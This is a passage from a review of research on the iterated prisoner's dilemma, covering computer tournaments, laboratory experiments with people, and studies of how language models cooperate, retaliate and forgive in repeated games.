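The case for generosity rests mainly on how the winners played. After CD, a round in which they cooperated and the opponent defected, their rates of cooperation clustered around one half. Some winners in formats without noise never cooperated after CD, but this group was absent in formats with noise. This evidence doesn't compare winners with losers. A few trained strategies also won many of the tournaments, so a rate that is common among winners may come from just one of them.

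The paper also uses a regression to estimate how rank changes with one trait when the other measured traits stay the same. A positive coefficient means a worse rank. The third column uses the coefficient to estimate how many places a strategy would lose in a field of 101 if its CD rate rose from 0, as in TFT, to 1/3.

| Format | Regression coefficient for cooperating after CD | Places lost | Simple rank correlation |
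|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 0.297 | 10 | 0.226 |
| Fixed length with noise | 0.064 | 2 | 0.337 |
| Random ending | 0.412 | 14 | 0.458 |
| Random ending with noise | 0.292 | 10 | 0.609 |

Cooperating after CD goes with a worse rank in every format. "Be generous in noise" can therefore mean only that generosity hurts rank least in noisy matches of fixed length. When noisy matches end at random, generosity hurts rank as much as it does in matches with neither noise nor random endings. The simple correlations, which don't hold the other traits constant, don't even show the least harm in noisy tournaments. Glynatsi and colleagues acknowledge in their results that generosity tends to lower performance, but they say in their discussion that it helps even without noise.

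The regression does not prove that generosity is a mistake, either. A straight line cannot show that an intermediate level is best, and the gain from generosity in a noisy match comes mostly from the first small amount. The regression also does not show which traits work well together. A CD rate of 0.52 would make GTFT easy to exploit, but PSO Gambler Mem1 avoids this because its punishments last so long. Greater generosity also raises a player's overall cooperation rate, which the regression counts as a separate trait. In fixed-length tournaments without noise, cooperating more than the field's average is associated with a better rank (coefficient −0.468).

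That coefficient also complicates the advice to match the average. Glynatsi and colleagues interpret it as a reason to cooperate less than the average player, but a negative coefficient means the opposite. Their better evidence for the advice is that most winners cooperated about as often as the field, except in tournaments with both noise and random endings. They suggest that this explains TFT's early success, since copying opponents keeps its cooperation rate close to theirs. But a player could match the average by tossing a weighted coin, and provocable opponents would punish its defections. The winners' cooperation rates probably result from treating different opponents differently, which a player would not learn to do by aiming for the average.

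The evidence for envy has a similar weakness. Strategies that behaved more like zero-determinant strategies ranked better, and Glynatsi and colleagues treat this as a sign of mild extortion, although TFT would qualify by that measure too. Harper and colleagues provide more direct support, observing that top strategies exploit weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones. The trained strategies' success supports cleverness, but remembering more of the match hardly helps on its own, since going from no memory to remembering every round improves the predicted rank by only one place in a hundred.

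Random line-ups protect against conclusions that depend on a particular choice of opponents from the collection, but not against bias in the collection itself. All 195 strategies come from one library, which contains many variants of the same designs, and drawing more line-ups adds no new kind of opponent. The tournaments are also not thousands of independent tests, because the same strategies appear in many of them.

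Normalised ranks also can't measure the effect of anything that all the entrants share, such as the noise level or the number of rounds. In a field of five, the ranks are always 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, however much noise there is. Shared conditions must therefore have zero correlation with rank, and the paper's table gives 0.000. More noise did go with lower median scores (a correlation of −0.24).

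### The second tournament, rebuilt

Knight and colleagues tested Axelrod's original entries against new sets of opponents. They got the surviving Fortran code for the second tournament running again and connected it to Axelrod-Python without rewriting the entries' rules. They could not reproduce the 1980 run exactly, because Axelrod's final tournament program and his random numbers are lost.

In Knight and colleagues' reruns, 40 of the 63 programs changed rank, most by one to three places. The main surprise was Danny Champion's entry, which fell from second to 12th. Its code never set the starting value of a counter, so a count from one match could carry over into the next. The researchers corrected this bug but do not know whether it affected the original result.

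TFT's closest rival was Otto Borufsen's entry, which won 31 per cent of the reruns. It plays much like TFT but has ways of escaping from mutual defection and from alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative, and if so it switches to defection. With different random numbers, this considerably more complicated program might have won Axelrod's tournament, and he would have been explaining its success instead of TFT's.

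The field itself was very cooperative, with players cooperating in 75 per cent of moves. Knight and colleagues changed it in several ways:

| Field | TFT's rank | Best-ranked original entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original 63 | 1st | TFT |
| Original 63 with Stewart and Plotkin's strategies | 4th | Borufsen's, 2nd |
| Original 63 with 1 per cent noise | 28th | One that came 47th in 1980, 1st |
| 272 strategies | 57th | Borufsen's, 16th |
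| 272 strategies with 1 per cent noise | 70th | One that came 47th in 1980, 5th |
| 272 strategies with 5 per cent noise | 69th | One that came 36th in 1980, 3rd |

TFT usually won when the original entries still made up most of the field. Knight and colleagues tried every way of adding one, two, three or four of 209 newer strategies, which gave more than 78 million line-ups. TFT won 85 per cent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. These figures are not directly comparable with its 63 per cent of wins in the original field, because that figure counts single runs, in which luck matters, while the newcomer tournaments used scores averaged over 250 repetitions.

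In a summary of the work, Knight and colleagues write that the second tournament particularly suited TFT and that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake." The results support this about TFT's rank. The field of 272 is not neutral either, since it includes many of the opponents that the trained strategies learned to beat. But such training can't explain why some old entries did well with noise. Their authors wrote them for a game without errors, and features that helped little in 1980 became useful when accidents were common.

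### Other opponents, noise and shorter matches

Niceness still helps against most sets of opponents, provided that they can retaliate. In fixed-length matches, strategies that cooperate more often after mutual cooperation tend to rank better, with a correlation of −0.50 between this rate and normalised rank (lower ranks are better). The correlation weakens to −0.34 with random endings and −0.21 with noise. With both, it is +0.09, so a higher rate is associated with a slightly worse rank. The top five in that format include Prober 3 and Hard Prober, which open with a defection and keep defecting if the opponent seems not to retaliate. The rate only approximates niceness, because it includes rounds after one of the players has already defected.

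A field full of unresponsive strategies can also reward a first defection. When Mathieu and Delahaye combined two complete classes into a tournament of 2,048 strategies, the winner opened with a defection, then cooperated and played almost like TFT. It came only 16th among 66 strategies that included the best-known ones.

Axelrod's advice to be provocable holds in every format, as cooperating after mutual defection always correlates with a worse rank (0.41 to 0.62). Retaliation matters most in short matches, where a player has little time to recover what it loses by tolerating a defection. Permanent punishment also loses fewer points when few rounds remain. Grim trigger finishes outside the top fifteen in both fixed-length formats, but tenth with random endings and eighth with both random endings and noise.

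The success of generosity depends much more on the field. With Stewart and Plotkin's strategies added to Axelrod's second tournament, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first and GTFT with g = 1/3 came third, just ahead of TFT. There was no noise, but the players cooperated 73 per cent of the time, so a little tolerance often led back to cooperation. Neither generous strategy made the top sixteen in the field of 272, where the cooperation rate was 63 per cent and more opponents would exploit tolerance.

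Noise makes it more important to repair cooperation, but strategies can do this without ignoring defections at random. With 5 per cent noise, DBS won at least three quarters of Harper and colleagues' tournaments, although it did not win with 1 per cent noise. Spiteful TFT came ninth, even though two copies of it would soon have been defecting against each other permanently, so a harsh rule can still do well when few other players sustain cooperation. Repair also has limits. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) found that cooperation in simulated populations collapsed when more than about 15 per cent of moves went wrong.

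Forgiveness in Axelrod's sense remains the least tested of the properties. Glynatsi and colleagues recorded only how players responded to the previous round, so their rate of cooperation after DC mixes forgiveness with repentance. Cooperating after DC is associated with a worse rank in all four formats, and PSO Gambler Mem1 does well without ever doing so. The best evidence that forgiveness helps is Omega TFT, which came third in the noiseless field of 272, 54 places above TFT. Its main addition to TFT is a way out of feuds, but it also recognises other common patterns of play, so forgiveness may not account for the whole difference.

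## What people do when they play

A tournament shows which strategies score well, but people may not use those strategies. To find out which ones people do use, experimenters have them play each other for money in games that end at random. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University undergraduates play between 23 and 77 games each, with a randomly drawn partner for every game. T was 50 points, P was 25, S was 12, and R was 32, 40 or 48. The continuation probability w was 1/2 or 3/4. Each student played under only one of the six combinations of R and w.

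### When people start by cooperating

Grim trigger deters constant defection once w reaches (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.72 when R is 32, 0.40 when it is 40 and 0.08 when it is 48. By this test, cooperation can last in five of the six treatments. But students did not know whether their partner would reciprocate.

At w = 3/4 and R = 40, two TFT players expect 160 points each. A constant defector expects 125 points against a TFT player and 100 against another defector, while a TFT player expects 87 against a defector. Choosing TFT over constant defection therefore gains 35 points if the partner reciprocates and loses 13 if the partner always defects. TFT is the better choice if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is above 13/48, or 27 per cent. When R is 32, the gain falls to 3 points and the chance must be above 81 per cent.

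The table gives this minimum chance, how often students cooperated in the first round, and the estimated shares of four strategies late in the sessions.

| w | R | Chance of a reciprocator needed | Cooperated in first round | Always defect | TFT | Grim trigger | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | Never pays | 10% | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% | 78% | 10% | 4% | 8% |
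| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% | 53% | 38% | 0% | 7% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% | 11% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% | 0% | 56% | 12% | 8% |

Cooperation rose with both w and R, but only because students learned. In their first game with R = 40, 54 per cent opened with cooperation when w was 1/2 and 37 per cent when it was 3/4, the reverse of what the incentives would suggest. Over all games, the rates were 19 per cent when w was 1/2 and 61 per cent when it was 3/4.

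Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found the same pattern in data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising w from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating if their previous partner had done so.

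Niceness therefore depends heavily on the game and on recent experience. A point was worth 0.6 cents, so these students gained only 1 to 11 cents a round by defecting on a cooperator. Because the stakes were so small, the experiments are weaker evidence about people who have more to lose.

### TFT, grim trigger and always defect

Always defect and TFT accounted for about 80 per cent of the late play in the 2011 experiment. In a later experiment with 672 participants, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to specify their strategies as complete plans. Their survey reports the following shares, for payoffs equivalent to R = 32 and R = 48:

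| w | R | Always defect | TFT | Grim trigger | Suspicious TFT | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 53% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 25% | 19% | 36% | 3% | 3% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 12% | 30% | 35% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 32 | 14% | 39% | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 22% | 25% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Always defect, TFT and grim trigger together accounted for a majority of play in 15 of the 17 treatments across several studies, and for at least 70 per cent in 11. Win-stay, lose-shift was never common, despite its success in evolutionary simulations. Few people cooperated unconditionally, so most of those who were nice were also provocable.

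It is less certain how forgiving people are. In the 2011 estimates, grim trigger's share was 12 per cent when w was 3/4 and R was 48, but 35 per cent of people chose it when asked for a plan. Each treatment in 2011 had only about 45 students, and the standard error on TFT's share in the treatment with these values of w and R was 19 percentage points.

The estimates also depend on the list of candidate strategies. The 2011 analysis used six. When Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber reanalysed the same data with a longer list, the estimated share of always cooperate in the treatment with w = 3/4 and R = 40 fell from 30 per cent to zero, and that of grim trigger fell from 27 to 4 per cent. The new estimates were 22 per cent for tit for two tats and 35 per cent for a version of TFT that punishes each defection twice. The 30 per cent who had seemed unconditionally cooperative may have been slow to retaliate.

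In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022) reanalysed 12 experiments and found strong evidence that people randomise from round to round instead of following fixed rules such as TFT. If so, some people whom the usual method classifies as TFT or grim trigger players may be generous players who sometimes cooperate straight after a defection.

Dal Bó and Fréchette had answered an earlier version of this argument in their survey. After people had played four games, one of five fixed strategies (the three common ones, always cooperate and suspicious TFT) matched all of a person's moves 84 per cent of the time in games of two or more rounds, and 79 per cent of the time in games of three or more. The first figure is weak evidence, because a person tossing a coin would match one of the five in 75 per cent of two-round games. The second is better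 evidence, because coin-tossing would produce a match in only 47 per cent of three-round games and fewer of the longer ones. But it does not rule out the possibility that people randomise only after a defection.

### Leniency and forgiveness when moves go wrong

These experiments had no noise, so a defection was almost always deliberate. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, studied games in which moves could be changed by accident. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 people played games with w = 7/8, which gives an average of eight rounds. In the main treatments, each move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed, so at least one player's move was reversed in about a quarter of all rounds. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only the move their partner ended up making, not the one their partner had chosen.

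Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, so the ratio of benefit to cost was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Two further treatments used the ratio of 4, one with an error rate of 1/16 and the other with no errors.

Many participants wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. The candidate list therefore included several lenient strategies. Some, such as tit for two tats, also return to cooperation after punishing. Others, the lenient versions of grim trigger, wait for two or three consecutive rounds containing a defection and then defect forever. The table groups the estimated shares by whether a strategy is lenient and whether it returns to cooperation after punishing.

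| | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 4, error 1/16 | Ratio 4, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient and forgiving | 6% | 14% | 33% | 41% | 74% | 0% |
| Lenient, not forgiving | 12% | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 16% |
| Forgiving, not lenient | 25% | 13% | 11% | 10% | 4% | 29% |
| Neither (grim trigger) | 14% | 7% | 11% | 4% | 3% | 15% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 24% |
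| Defect in the first round | 43% | 17% | 19% | 23% | 10% | 16% |

Leniency and forgiveness are separate traits because a lenient player delays the first punishment, while a forgiving player ends punishment after it has begun. They also responded differently to changes in the payoffs in the experiment. Lenient strategies became far more common when the ratio rose from 1.5 to 2, but forgiving ones became more common only at 2.5 and above. At a ratio of 2, nearly half the participants seemed willing to overlook a defection or two but not to resume cooperation once they had given up on a partner.

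The moves follow the same pattern. After a partner's first defection, people kept cooperating 63 to 67 per cent of the time at ratios of 2 and above. At 1.5, Fudenberg and colleagues give 17 per cent in one place and 29 per cent in another. They measured forgiveness as how often players who initially cooperated, then defected after a partner's defection, went back to cooperating, whether or not the partner had done so first. The rate was 15 and 18 per cent at the two lower ratios and about a third at the two higher ones.

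Noise made people more lenient. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, they left a first defection unpunished 42 per cent of the time without errors, 77 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 66 per cent with a rate of 1/8. Fudenberg and colleagues did not expect the drop at the higher error rate and do not explain it.

Some of this apparent leniency could be generosity, because the estimation method misclassifies generous tit-for-tat as a strategy that waits for three defections before retaliating. When Fudenberg and colleagues added randomising strategies to the list, most of the leniency remained, so people seemed to track more than the last round. The method probably overstates how many people never forgive, because it counts punishments longer than two rounds as permanent.

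Other experiments with imperfect information support the main result. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, strategies that start by cooperating and are lenient or forgiving in more elaborate ways than TFT averaged 51 per cent of play when players could not reliably observe each other's choices, and 15 per cent when they could. In Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025), each player received a noisy signal of the other's move, and people were more lenient when the two players' signals were independent than when they were correlated. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one repeat of the Harvard study. The repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

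More recent work has begun to treat leniency as a standard category. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, a 2026 experiment with 394 Purdue University students, offered ten strategies for each of 25 games. It sorted them by when they first defect, calling a strategy "unfriendly" if it defects in the first round, "provocable" if it punishes the first defection at once, and "lenient" if it does not. By this definition tit for two tats is not provocable, even though it eventually retaliates.

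### What the strategies earned

Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the estimated mixture of players.

| | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| TFT (forgiving) | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Grim trigger after three defections (lenient) | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
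| Tit for two tats (both) | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |

At a ratio of 1.5, where defectors were common, each trait lowered the score and the strategy always defect did best. At each higher ratio, the best strategy anyone used was lenient. At a ratio of 2 it was grim trigger with a delay of two rounds, at 2.5 it was a version of tit for two tats that punishes twice, and at 4 it was tit for two tats.

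Either trait alone provided most of the benefit. At a ratio of 4, forgiveness alone and leniency alone each earned about 5 points more than grim trigger, but having both added less than 1 point more. One likely reason is that most other players were lenient. When TFT punished an accident, these players often ignored the punishment, so the long feuds that occur between two TFT players did not start.

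Nice strategies did not earn the highest possible scores. At ratios of 2.5 and 4, a player who defected in the first round and then played tit for two tats would have beaten every strategy in use, though by less than 1 per cent. At a ratio of 2, a similar variation on lenient grim trigger would have had a larger advantage, with the best nice strategy earning 5.3 per cent less. No players were estimated to use these strategies.

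At a ratio of 4, 23 per cent of people always defected, although this earned 29 per cent less than tit for two tats. Some of them almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more. Leniency did not seem to come from kindness, because how much people gave to a stranger in a separate task did not predict whether they let a first defection go unpunished.

### People against extortionate and generous programs

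In these experiments people played one another, so a player's generosity varied along with everything else about them. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) fixed one side of the game by using computer programs as opponents. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four zero-determinant programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, in the same proportions as Axelrod's.

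The last column below gives what each program would earn in a long match against someone who always cooperated.

| Program | Chance of cooperating after CC, CD, DC, DD | Earned per round | Would earn from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0.69, 0, 0.54, 0 | €0.192 | €0.37 |
| Mild extortion | 0.86, 0, 0.79, 0 | €0.208 | €0.33 |
| Mild generosity | 1, 0.08, 1, 0.15 | €0.235 | €0.30 |
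| Strong generosity | 1, 0.18, 1, 0.36 | €0.237 | €0.30 |

The extortionate programs outscored every person they played. The strongly extortionate program earned about 19 cents a round and its opponents 13, while the strongly generous program earned about 24 cents and its opponents 28. But the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with them in 67.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 34.2 per cent with the extortionate programs.

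The gap in cooperation widened during the game. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Against extortioners, it rose from 30 to 40 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortioners never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

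When people cooperated with the strong extortioner in ten percentage points fewer rounds, they earned 1.1 cents less a round and the program earned 2.9 cents less. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal to cooperate as punishment for unfair treatment, and more than half the participants said that equality had influenced their decisions. The financial incentive to cooperate was similar against the strong extortioner and the strongly generous program. In a long match, switching from constant defection to constant cooperation would gain a person about 9 cents a round against the extortioner and 8 against the generous program.

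People may also have found it harder to learn that cooperating with an extortioner would raise their payoff. The extortionate programs opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a person had to cooperate for one round with no payoff before the program might cooperate in return. Even then, the strong extortioner cooperated only about half the time. The generous programs cooperated from the start, so a person who also cooperated was rewarded immediately.

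## Language models as players

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in response to a written prompt. To have one play the prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter describes the payoffs and the moves so far and asks for the next move. After each round, the experimenter adds both players' moves to the prompt, which is the model's only record of the match, and asks again.

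### Early profiles, 2023 and 2024

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in ten-round games with payoffs of T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. One opponent defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round one, then defected in every later round. In the 2025 journal version, Akata and colleagues report that this unforgiving play persisted when they changed the labels, the cover story and the length of the game.

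GPT-4's play resembled grim trigger. Continuing to defect also earned it more points, because the opponent never retaliated. It earned 90, while TFT would have earned 74, so a player who only wanted points would have made the same moves from round two on. But GPT-4 was not playing only for points, since it cooperated in all ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator and earned 80 points, when it could have earned 100 by defecting throughout.

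Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. It started cooperating again in round three, much as people become more lenient when players can make mistakes.

Fontana and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play longer matches, of 100 rounds each, against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Each model played 100 matches at each probability. All three models were usually nice. The matches against an opponent that always cooperated are the most informative, because opponents that defect first inflate a model's niceness score. GPT-3.5 had the lowest niceness score, but it still completed more than half of these matches without defecting. A model with a chance of about 0.7 per cent of defecting in each round would defect at least once in about half of its 100-round matches.

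The models differed more in their response to defections. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time unless the opponent always cooperated, and grim trigger fitted its moves best however hostile the opponent was. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents who defected most of the time, but its cooperation rose steeply once they cooperated in 60 to 70 per cent of rounds. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best-fitting strategy shifted from grim trigger to always cooperate as opponents became friendlier.

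No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory in the same matches. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 retaliated against hostile opponents without forgiving them, and forgave friendly opponents without retaliating. But random opponents don't respond to punishment or forgiveness, so these matches can't show whether Llama 3 would have restored cooperation with a player who reciprocated.

### Profiles of newer models

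Singh and colleagues entered language models in a tournament against 240 strategies and concluded that the models were nice, provocable and generous. The evidence is weak, because they do not name the models or report scores for these traits. When opponents switched strategy in the middle of a match, the models recovered in 3.7 rounds and ten human players in 5.4, according to the results table, but the introduction describes the models as slower than people. Some of the payoffs also look impossible. With the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates in 81.4 per cent of rounds can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points, but the table gives 4.25.

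Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured the traits more directly. They described the previous round and asked each model for its next move, 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes. They also asked 50 times for an opening move. The prompt used the standard payoffs but called the moves L and R and did not name the game. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

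| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | GTFT |

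Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google, was the only model that sometimes opened with defection. All five models were provocable, but only Llama 3.3 was generous. It left 26 per cent of defections unpunished, which is below the 35 per cent ceiling that Akin's conditions set for a player with its other rates. The models differed most in forgiveness, which ranged from none in GPT-4o to complete in Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic.

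Claude's strategy, Forgiver, punishes a defection once and then cooperates, whatever the other player did in the meantime. After a mistake, two copies of Forgiver take turns defecting, as two TFT players do, but the next mistake always restores cooperation. If errors are rare, the copies therefore spend half their time cooperating and half taking turns defecting, and they average 2.75 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two TFT players.

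Forgiver is also easy to exploit in matches that may end soon. A constant defector gets 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds, starting with 5, so it averages 3 over an even number of rounds and more than 3 over an odd number. Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were best replies to themselves in an endless match. When each round had a 1 per cent chance of being the last, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies still were.

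*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. The models played ten-round games with neutral letter labels, and the prompt told them the number of rounds. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The next table shows how often some of the models cooperated after each move by the opponent. These rates pool ten cooperation games, four of which were versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

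| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso classes the Claude models and GPT-4.1 as strict reciprocators, close to TFT, and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, close to grim trigger. These rates can't support that distinction. Both TFT and grim trigger would score zero in the last column, which measures generosity, and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher there than GPT-4.1. Telling the two strategies apart would require knowing how each model responds when an opponent returns to cooperation.

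The overall cooperation rates should also be compared with care because the models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other and fixed strategies such as TFT. Nine larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. A reciprocator cooperates less when it meets more defectors, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from their opponents. Opponents can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time even after the other player had cooperated.

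Comparisons within the group of sixteen avoid this problem and show large changes between generations. In OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 in Gemini 3.

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had found the opposite contrast between the two companies a year earlier, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They ran seven tournaments, most of which mixed one OpenAI model and one Google model with ten hand-written strategies. OpenAI's model cooperated more in every one. The seventh put three language models together with a random player and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy. The models continued mutual cooperation at least 98 per cent of the time, but responded to defections very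 differently:

| Model | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% |

Claude 3 Haiku was generous enough to be exploitable. By Akin's conditions, a player with its other rates can leave at most 57 per cent of defections unpunished without being exploitable, and Haiku exceeded that limit. The models' rates also depended on their opponents. In a tournament where matches had the same chance of ending after each round but most opponents were hand-written strategies, GPT-4o mini had cooperated after only 16 per cent of CD rounds.

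The same model can cooperate at very different rates in two studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves in one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments and 28.5 per cent in Affonso's experiment. The figures for GPT-4o mini are 88 and 50 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B always continued mutual cooperation when Pal and colleagues asked it, but Affonso found that it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated. The studies differ in their opponents, payoffs, prompts and stated game length, any of which could contribute to these differences. A label such as "forgiving" or "ruthless" therefore describes how a model behaved in a particular experiment, and gives little basis for generalising about its developer.

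### Strategies that models write in advance

Researchers can also ask a model for a complete strategy and then run it as a program. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* because earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles. GPT-4o turned the strategy descriptions into code.

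The cooperative and neutral strategies usually opened with cooperation and then played much like TFT, while the aggressive ones usually opened with defection. Willis and colleagues tested the strategies in a population of twelve players, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, a player drew a strategy at random from those written for its attitude. After each round of matches, a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, replaced another player chosen at random. This continued until all the players had the same attitude.

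In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows how often a population that started with four players of each attitude ended up entirely aggressive. If the attitudes made no difference to scores, this would happen in 33 per cent of runs.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Plain prompt | Game disguised as a story | Strategy revised by the model | Plain prompt, 10% of moves flipped |
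|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 13% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% | 14% |

Aggressive players usually lost for the same reason that always defect loses to TFT in a mixed population. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies, an aggressive and a cooperative player each averaged 1.89 points a round when they met, while two cooperative players averaged 2.98 and two aggressive players 1.00. Neutral players also cooperated with cooperative ones, so two thirds of the starting population earned nearly the maximum from one another.

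Noise made aggressive outcomes more common for every model, which is consistent with mistakes setting off feuds between strategies that resemble TFT. When eight of the twelve players were aggressive at the start and 10 per cent of moves went wrong, the newer models' populations became entirely aggressive in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. If neither type of player had an advantage, the expected figure would be 67 per cent, the same as the aggressive players' starting share.

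The fourth column shows the results after each model criticised and rewrote its own strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that this may make aggression more viable, because aggressive players' scores came closer to those of cooperative players. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the payoffs suggest a less worrying explanation, which is that the revised "aggressive" strategies were much more cooperative. After revision, two aggressive players averaged 2.43 points instead of 1.00, and cooperative players earned 2.77 from aggressive ones instead of 1.89. Once the three attitudes play alike, chance has more influence on which one takes over, and the result moves toward 33 per cent.

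The models' inclinations do not fully explain the differences between developers in this experiment. Zúñiga Bolívar had each developer's model turn its own strategies into code, so a coding error could look like a difference in inclination. The results also rest on a single set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Google's two models differed from each other more than some models from different companies did.

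### What changes a profile

Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models how likely each round was to be the last. When that chance was 75 per cent, the probability of another round (w) was only 0.25, which is too low for any nice strategy to be collectively stable with the standard payoffs.

| Chance that a round is the last | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
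| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Unlike GPT-4o mini, Gemini responded to the shorter horizon in line with theory. The tournaments had 24 players and ran for five generations, and higher-scoring types gained copies. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen, and GPT-4o mini was gone by the third generation.

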